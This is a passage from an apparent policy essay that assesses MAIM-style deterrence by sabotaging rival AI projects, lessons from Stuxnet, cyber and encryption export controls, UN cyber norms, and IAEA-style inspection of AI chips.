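MAIM borrows the idea of mutual vulnerability from MAD, but has a state act before its rival finishes building an AI system rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that their case rests on the features of AI and that the parallel with MAD is only a teaching aid.

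Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) removes what made mutual assured destruction stable. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes for enforcement.

A formal model shows what else is lost. In the nuclear case of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

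(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. With π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020. If D doubles, the threshold rises to 2,020, so more destructive weapons discourage a first strike. In the model's other case, a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans), D drops out of the formula because a state that waits can still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival's AI. The size of the catastrophe therefore gives the state no reason to wait.

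Reliable sabotage would change that result. A state that could stop its rival's project would make itself safer by holding back, and D would matter again. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on how well sabotage works.

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on whether states would dare to carry out the sabotage. As evidence that they might, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did neither, and both countries got the bomb. The preventive strikes that did take place, on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, hit states without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them.

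### Seeing a rival cross the line

A satellite can photograph a large data centre, and its owner cannot easily hide its heat. Malware has no such signature, so MAIM avoids one problem that troubled cyber deterrence. But the trigger for sabotage is what the chips are doing, and a photograph cannot show whether they are running automated research or a chatbot service. Jason Ross Arnold's guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

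The most systematic criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would rather stop such development much earlier. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and the defender must be able to monitor that line and explain it. The defender must also be able and willing to respond. The rival must stand to lose more than it would gain, and it must take those losses and gains into account.

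MIRI considers the red line the weakest part of MAIM. Even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and later training or added tools can make a model more capable after testing. Automation also advances in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. The line may already be blurring, since Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. MIRI also considers the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

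Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own is a clear enough trigger for sabotage. The policy analyst David Abecassis had objected that this process might take only days or weeks, but they say most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. Their example is the American power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though Washington has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

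The power grid is a poor guide to whether AI powers can deter each other by threatening sabotage. The difficulty and low military value of attacking the grid may explain its safety from cyberattack at least as well as fear of retaliation does. A blackout is also obvious to everyone, while a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI each month gives its rivals no comparable moment at which to act. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore repeats cyber deterrence's mistake of not setting a clear threshold for action.

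### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI training with Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm made the plant's centrifuges, which concentrate uranium by spinning it, run too fast and break. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred the damage from Iran's replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Natanz had about 9,000 at the time, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so the worm probably destroyed about 11 percent of them.

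Iran also shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, which limited further damage. Albright and colleagues concluded in February 2011 that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion but had neither stopped nor delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Iran Times pointed out that Iran's Press TV quoted only the second half of that finding. But Jones (2011) supported that half in *What Cyber Attack?*, finding from international inspectors' data that production had stayed steady. Albright and Stricker concluded in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered by the end of that year.

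Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary. American officials claimed eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. But the Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) calls the evidence of any impact inconclusive and suggests that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Stuxnet probably delayed the enrichment plant's expansion by about a year, but it had little visible effect on enriched uranium output.

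Some observers think the discovery of Stuxnet mattered more than the damage it did. In this view, which Perkovich and Levite report without endorsing, Iran's leaders accepted limits on their nuclear programme because the worm showed them that they could not keep a bomb project secret. David Albright told CBS News in 2011 that the worm had "hit their confidence". The timing does not support this theory, because the worm became public in 2010 and Iran did not agree to freeze parts of its programme until November 2013, after much tighter oil sanctions and the election of a new president. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, credits Stuxnet with buying time for diplomats but calls it a mistake to think that the worm pushed either side to negotiate.

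The worm was also discovered by accident, because a coding error let it spread outside Iran. A government that wanted to produce the same shock on purpose would have to give up its access to the rival's network.

Secrecy causes a further problem for MAIM, because sabotage does not deter developers who mistake it for a bug. Training runs often go wrong without any interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. That holds for a government deciding whether a project is worth pursuing, but a state is supposed to use the escalating steps to tell a rival to stop, and for that the rival has to know who is objecting and to what.

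Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that states find cyber options most attractive when deterrence is intact (abstract at synapsesocial.com). A state may choose malware because it does not want to use bombs, so its rival could take covert sabotage as a sign that nothing worse will follow. Iran did suffer much worse, but only after fifteen years.

### Would a data centre be easier to stop?

While Natanz was still recovering, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) explained why a plant like it is hard to eliminate. Iran could replace or move its thousands of interchangeable pieces, whereas a reactor puts billions of dollars of hard-to-replace equipment in one place. A large AI data centre resembles the plant in that its chips are interchangeable, but it resembles a reactor in that they cost billions of dollars and come from few suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre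 underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

A missile could therefore set back an AI project by more than Stuxnet set back Iran. But a trained model is a file, and copies stored elsewhere can survive the destruction of a data centre. MIRI adds that developers who discover a corrupted training run can return to an earlier version. Recursive self-improvement also doesn't need to happen in one place, since thousands of AI systems doing the research could run in many data centres. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

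MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, "Superintelligence Rising" and "AI 2027", in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The essay reports that sabotage never halted AI development in the games observed, even when it included physical strikes. The sample is small, and the results depend on what the organisers assume sabotage can do.

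Delay alone may not deter anyone. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 1,000, its project costs 10 and it faces no other punishment. Joseph Nye's definition of deterrence implies that the government will go ahead unless its chance of success is 1 percent or less. Sabotage that ruined nine projects in ten would still leave an expected gain of 100 for a cost of 10. MIRI concludes that a defender would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would be much more likely to escalate.

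*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, raises a related objection: a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about the most it could lose by defying the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Threats could steer the rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection, and its defiance would reveal its intentions. This makes MAIM harder to refute, because stopping a project, slowing it and exposing a hostile rival would all count as success. The same difficulty arose with persistent engagement in cyberspace. But Hendrycks and Khoja also make the stronger claim that MAIM deters destabilising projects, and MAIM should be judged on that claim.

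AI could also make sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race, but they warn that better surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and they consider that dangerously unstable.

### The risk of acting on the threat

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valued project risks retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance, since China could steal the leading model or keep enough nuclear weapons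 safe to retaliate. Governments currently regard training AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The RAND critics fear an attack by mistake. They expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" if each side is watching for a threshold that neither can see clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger and that communication and inspections would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without MAIM. But under MAIM, states would also prepare more cyberattacks on each other's AI projects in peacetime. Perkovich and Levite warn that a state that finds an intrusion in its military command systems during a crisis may mistake spying for the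 start of an attack. An intrusion into an AI project that both sides consider decisive could cause the same alarm.

### Opposite lessons from the Cold War

RAND researchers have since used nuclear history to recommend nearly the reverse of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" combines dispersed and hardened facilities with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI.

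Both sides of this debate can correctly cite the Cold War. Strategists thought that shielding cities from missiles was destabilising, because a protected country could attack without fear, but that protecting the missiles themselves was stabilising, because a country that was sure it could retaliate had no need to fire early. MAIM treats a data centre like a city, which should stay exposed, while Frelinger and Mueller treat it more like a missile silo. If one project could suddenly make a country dominant, protecting it would frighten rivals, as MAIM implies. If progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, protecting data centres would give rival countries less reason to panic.

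Researchers have also studied whether states would hold back without threats. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how severe the dangers must be before pausing serves their interests. The leading state may be strong enough to pause, while the trailing state is tempted to take fewer precautions. The paper cites earlier work that calls the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. If so, hidden sabotage could destroy the trust that both sides need.

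Governments have shown little sign of following MAIM. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms, and that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. Rendall and colleagues judged in October that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. By then, catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The forecast that states will sabotage a bid for dominance could still be right, because states may not think one has begun, and successful covert sabotage would look like an ordinary failed training run.

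## Arms control applied to software

The 1972 treaty on missile defences, which proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction hold up as a model, was one of many agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons. Diplomats have discussed similar limits for computer attacks since 1998, when Russia first raised the subject at the UN General Assembly. By then the United States had spent years treating encryption software as a weapon that required an export licence.

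### What arms control needs

Steven Miller, a specialist in international security, compares nuclear and cyber technology in a chapter of Perkovich and Levite's edited collection. He divides nuclear arms control into three kinds of measure: treaties that limited the number or type of weapons, treaties that gave the two sides ways to communicate in a crisis, and confidence-building measures that had them share information, such as advance notice of missile tests.

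Arms control requires weapons that both sides can define, count and inspect. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Both sides must also gain from the limits. The two superpowers did because each feared nuclear war.

Verification matters because a state has a reason to cheat whenever

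g > q × L

Here g is what the state gains by secretly breaking the limit, q is the chance that the other side finds out, and L is what the state would lose if it did. If the state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 50 if discovered, the limit holds only if the chance of discovery is at least 20 percent. Satellites had a much better chance than that of spotting a field of missile silos.

Miller concludes that cyberspace has "too many relevant actors, too few countable objects, and too little verifiability" for treaties of this kind. Inspection could also make a cyber weapon useless, just as demonstrating it can, because the inspector would learn which flaw to patch.

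Miller is even more doubtful about stopping the spread of cyber weapons, which he calls a "nonstarter". Building a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and few suppliers have the equipment to produce either. Hackers need no such scarce material. Miller traces this difference to the history of the two technologies. Nuclear technology began as a secret weapon under a government monopoly, and its civilian uses developed slowly and were mostly disappointing. Computers spread through a competitive market before security became a concern, so governments that wanted to restrict dangerous uses were dealing with a technology that companies and households already owned.

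Miller expects more from crisis communication and confidence-building. Computer attacks happen fast and victims may not know who is responsible, so a state could easily retaliate against the wrong country.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments were almost its only users until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing the ability to read them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that the agency warned an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would violate arms export regulations. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the NSA negotiated with academics, who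 accepted a limited security review of their research.

For the next two decades the US government classified encryption products as munitions. Companies could not sell strong encryption products abroad unless the products included a spare key for the authorities. Officials measured strength mainly by key length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. Forty bits was a common export limit in the 1990s. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In January 1997 a graduate student with about 250 computers found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

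Key length thus gave officials something to define and count, which software rarely offers. But they could not control copies of the software. In 1991 the computer scientist Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email and files, which soon spread abroad. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls of the early 1990s as increasingly ineffective at stopping the spread of cryptography. Foreign companies had no reason to help, because they could sell strong encryption to customers American companies had to turn away.

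In 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept a copy of each key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that only two of 320 public comments were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose a code whose keys the government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could bypass the government's access and still encrypt their calls.

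The controls also faced a constitutional challenge in the US. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the program, his academic paper about it, or a set of instructions in plain English. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), later regulations exempted source code on paper but not the same code on a floppy disk. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. The judges ruled two to one that programmers use source code to express ideas and that this licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained speech.

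The court withdrew that opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case, so it never became settled precedent. But the government had announced a new policy two weeks earlier. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. Programmers could post open source code online if they told the bureau where to find it.

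Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which may have given the NSA some extra years of access. But the determined users who worried the agency most could still get strong encryption, and American software companies lost sales. The controls also weakened security in the United States because designers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. These options were still causing vulnerabilities in 2015, long after the export limits had ended.

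Vermeer concludes that AI policymakers should be wary of any measure that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The warning applies well to open weights, since anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on. It applies less to weights that a company keeps on its own guarded servers, and hardly at all to controls on chips, which are physical objects.

### A definition that caught the defenders

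The next attempt at export control had a more sympathetic purpose. During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, activists discovered that repressive governments were spying on them with software from Western companies. Just Security names FinFisher as one intended target of the new controls. Its makers marketed it to secret police agencies, and it exploited weaknesses in how programs update themselves to install spyware on a victim's computer.

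Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states, including the United States and Russia, that keeps common lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Members promise to require export licences for everything on the lists, but the arrangement cannot force them to. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists and tried to define it by what the code does (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

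The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the US draft rule. It covers software that someone has specially designed or modified to do the following:

(avoid monitoring tools OR defeat protective countermeasures) AND (extract or change data OR make a program run outside instructions)

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. One protective countermeasure is a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

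Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's web browser. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that escapes the browser's sandbox and opens the computer's calculator. Her program defeats a countermeasure and makes the browser run instructions from outside, so it counts as intrusion software, even though it does no harm.

The drafters had seen part of this problem and did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled two things related to it:

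- Systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. This covered FinFisher, but also penetration-testing products, with which companies attack their own networks to find weak points.
- Technology required to develop intrusion software. This could cover the researcher's explanation to the German company of how her program works.

Privacy International, a campaign group that had pressed for controls on spyware, reported that officials involved in the drafting had never intended to catch legitimate research tools. *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) explains that the drafters wanted to judge software by its technical features to avoid the difficulty of judging anyone's intentions. It argues that this approach fails for software in general, and the Boston researcher's program illustrates the problem, since a spy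 could use it after changing one line.

The US draft rule of May 2015 made matters worse. Its controls explicitly covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally refuse licences for products that could exploit a zero-day (a software flaw the vendor does not yet know about), and could ask to see source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research.

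US export rules do not cover information that is already public. The Boston researcher could therefore have published her method for anyone to read, including criminals, without a licence, but she might have needed one to tell the browser's maker about it privately. According to Hinck, she might also have needed one to show her work to a foreign colleague in the United States.

### From the tool to its user

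The proposed rule drew almost 300 comments. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye opposed it, as did digital rights groups. Many commenters objected that the definition was too broad, that licences would burden ordinary security work, and that controls on technology could cripple research. The government withdrew the draft and went back to Wassenaar to change the agreement's text. Its negotiators failed in December 2016 but succeeded a year later, with help from Katie Moussouris and other security specialists.

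The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main changes. The controls on tools replaced "communication with" intrusion software with "command and control" of it, which better describes a spyware operator's console. Products that only provide basic software updates were exempt. The controls on technology no longer covered vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, so the Boston researcher could send her report. But SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* found the wording still broad and potentially harmful.

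The 2021 US rule kept the definition of intrusion software and made most of the distinctions in a licence exception. Exporters can send the listed items to most countries without a licence, but not to certain governments or embargoed countries. They lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without its owner's permission. This condition distinguishes penetration testers from spies, which the technical definition could not do.

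The bureau expected the rule to have little effect on trade. In 2020, companies made 980 shipments in the existing categories that the rule changed, and about one in eight went to countries for which they would now need a licence. A final rule in May 2022 treated some government customers in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan more strictly, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022).

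The controls have had some success against spyware companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the best-known sellers, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with supplying Turkey without a licence. Both companies had offices and managers within reach of the law, unlike a criminal who downloads a tool from a forum.

But licensing works only if the government is willing to refuse licenses. Israel adopts the Wassenaar lists into its law, yet it approved sales of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to governments that used it against journalists and activists. In November 2021, the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist because of what its customers had done. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) had already pointed out that many problems remained in applying multilateral export controls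 to offensive security tools.

### Eleven norms for governments

While the export lists restricted tools, diplomats at the UN tried to restrict how governments used them. In July 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under three of them, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, harm the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful attacks. Under the other eight, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the relevant information before blaming anyone, help each other prosecute criminals, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, assist countries that ask for help, keep supply chains secure and encourage people to report vulnerabilities.

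That December the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The next group of experts, from 25 states, had to explain how existing international law applies to cyber operations, but it ended in June 2017 without a report. The United States and its allies wanted the text to confirm that states could invoke self-defence and that the laws of war apply. Cuba objected publicly that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China also resisted.

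The General Assembly then set up two rival groups. Russia proposed one, which was open to every member, and the United States backed the other, a smaller group of experts. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, so the whole UN membership had now accepted what experts from 20 states had first agreed. In July 2025 the members agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to begin work in 2026. It decides by consensus, has no inspectors and cannot rule that a state has broken a norm.

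States have kept the norms unevenly:

| Norm | What happened | What complicates the case |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage critical infrastructure | Russian hackers cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015, five months after the experts' report. | Russia denied responsibility, and the two countries were already in conflict. |
| Do not knowingly let attackers use your territory | Ransomware gangs have operated from Russia for years. | Russia arrested members of one gang, REvil, in January 2022 after American requests. Cooperation collapsed when it invaded Ukraine. |
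| Help states that ask | The FBI helped Albania investigate an Iranian attack on its government systems in 2022. | Both countries belong to NATO, so the United States would probably have helped anyway. |

The wording also leaves room for dangerous behaviour. The norm on infrastructure forbids activity that violates a state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its operation. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon broke into American utilities and stayed there, but has not been shown to have damaged them, so Beijing could deny breaking the norm even if it admitted the intrusions. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid.

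Defenders of the norms reply that violations do not make them pointless, just as burglaries do not make a law against burglary pointless, and that shared rules help victims find allies. In February 2020 Britain, the United States and many other countries jointly blamed Russian military intelligence for attacks on Georgian websites and broadcasters, and the United States cited the framework of responsible state behaviour. But public blame did not stop Russia from attacking Ukraine's satellite communications two years later. As with persistent engagement, a fair test would need a comparison, in this case between attacks on targets the norms protect and attacks on similar targets they do not, and most of the data are secret.

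### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a binding treaty, the Digital Geneva Convention, which he compared to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protecting civilians in wartime. Governments would agree not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and to report vulnerabilities to software makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body would investigate attacks and name the states responsible, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities.

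Events soon supported his point about stockpiles. In May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a ransomware worm that disrupted British hospitals and spread through a Windows flaw. The NSA had discovered the flaw and built a tool to exploit it, and unknown hackers had obtained and published the tool. Smith compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. But the military no longer has a missile once it is stolen, and the thief can fire it only once. The NSA still had its tool after the leak, North Korea used a copy in May, and Russia used another in June for NotPetya.

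No government adopted Microsoft's proposed Digital Geneva Convention. The Geneva Conventions regulate armed conflict between parties who can usually identify each other, whereas most cyber operations are secret and happen in peacetime. Governments also had little reason to give up vulnerabilities that their spies relied on, and Microsoft was asking them to protect its own industry. In 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a promise not to help governments attack innocent users. The same year, France launched the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration that Russia and China did not sign.

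### The US–China agreement of 2015

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached a much narrower agreement. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The agreement did not mention any kind of software or restrict ordinary espionage. Chinese spies could still copy a government's personnel files without breaking it, as they had recently done at the US Office of Personnel Management.

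FireEye, which investigated break-ins for many large companies, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It counted more than 60 active intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. Over that period it found 262 compromised networks, 182 of them in the United States. The decline began more than a year before the agreement, but FireEye found that the steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, when the US government was threatening sanctions.

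Xi's reorganisation of the military explains part of the fall, and it complicates the case for deterrence too. Other explanations cast doubt on the count itself. Chinese hackers may have turned to other countries, and the Russian security company Kaspersky reported a sharp rise in Chinese attacks on Russian organisations in 2016. They may also have become harder to detect. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the next day.

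Later evidence supports the idea that FireEye missed some of the activity. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with taking part in a campaign, running since about 2014, to break into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. By entering one provider, the hackers could reach many of its customers, so a count of compromised networks could fall while theft continued. Prosecutors linked the men to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which appears to have taken over much of this work from the military.

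By then American officials had stopped defending the agreement. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds" of it. In July 2021 the United States and its allies accused hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security of breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. That month US prosecutors also charged four Chinese men over the theft of trade secrets in a separate campaign.

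The agreement, together with the threats that preceded it, probably reduced theft for a year or two. It met some of the preconditions of arms control. There were only two parties, the forbidden conduct was fairly clear, and private security companies provided rough verification. In the formula above, these companies raised q, the chance that China would be caught.

The agreement's weak point was its lack of mutual gain. The United States maintained that it did not steal trade secrets for its companies, so it had nothing comparable to give up. China's main reward was avoiding sanctions and having a successful summit. When President Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, partly over stolen technology, Beijing had less to lose by resuming the theft.

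### What arms control contributed

Limits on conduct have generally fared better than limits on tools, although Russia broke the norm against damaging infrastructure within months. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is an arms control precedent for limiting conduct. It faced much the same problem as Wassenaar, because industry uses many toxic chemicals. It defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, so a factory may make a toxic chemical for a peaceful use but not for killing people. The 2021 US rule uses a similar test based on whether the owner of a computer has given permission. The convention also lets inspectors visit factories and check how much of a chemical they hold, but there is no equivalent inspection for software.

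Diplomats also took much of their vocabulary from arms control, including confidence-building measures and verification. These ideas gave rivals something to negotiate even when they could not agree on limits. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged notices about missiles since the 1980s, for messages about computer incidents. Washington sent its warning before the 2016 election through this channel. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of officials for governments to contact during a serious incident. Miller thought modest measures like these would transfer best. They let governments ask questions and deliver warnings, though Moscow could still ignore the one it received in 2016.

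## Nuclear models for international control of AI

Cyber arms control failed largely because inspectors had almost nothing to count. Frontier AI looks more promising for arms control because developers train it on thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Many researchers have therefore returned to nuclear history for ways to control AI.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

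Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She sorts them into four problem areas:

- Early development of a transformative technology. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project. One study concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of a long secret lead.
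- International security and strategy. A model from 2022 combines an arms race with a patent race and finds that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner.
- International institutions and agreements, such as inspection agencies and treaties.
- Domestic safety regulation. Several works want AI developers to prove that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear regulators require.

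The standard objections to nuclear models are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that consists mostly of software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas there was little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy has three uses that do not require close similarity. It supplies concepts for thinking about strategic competition, provides examples of failed approaches to avoid, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s, for example, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control. That precedent makes a proposal for an international monopoly on advanced computing seem less outlandish.

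She is right about these uses, but none of them predicts whether a policy will work. Bohr's example shows only that leaders once heard a bold idea. Someone who recommends inspections because they worked for uranium also has to show that AI depends on something like uranium. The sample is also biased toward the analogy, because Hatz selected works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations.

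### An inspection agency

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors work much like auditors. A country declares its material, and the inspectors compare each plant's records with their own measurements:

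material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

The IAEA's method relies on the fact that every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is hard to make and which instruments can detect. The agency has still failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone.

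Inspectors could apply the same formula to chips by taking the number a data centre had, adding purchases, subtracting retired chips and comparing the result with a count on site. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification that Hatz cites, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024), who also favour controls on computing hardware, point out that chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find.

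A complete count of chips would also not show how they are used. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model, and inspectors would need usage records or monitoring devices to tell which. Those could reveal trade secrets or military work. Jeffrey Ding found a similar problem in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. For complex technologies, helping a rival required a great deal of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

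Getting states to agree on controls may be harder than counting what they hold. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. RAND researchers led by Benjamin Boudreaux conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons succeeded two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. Boudreaux and his colleagues doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

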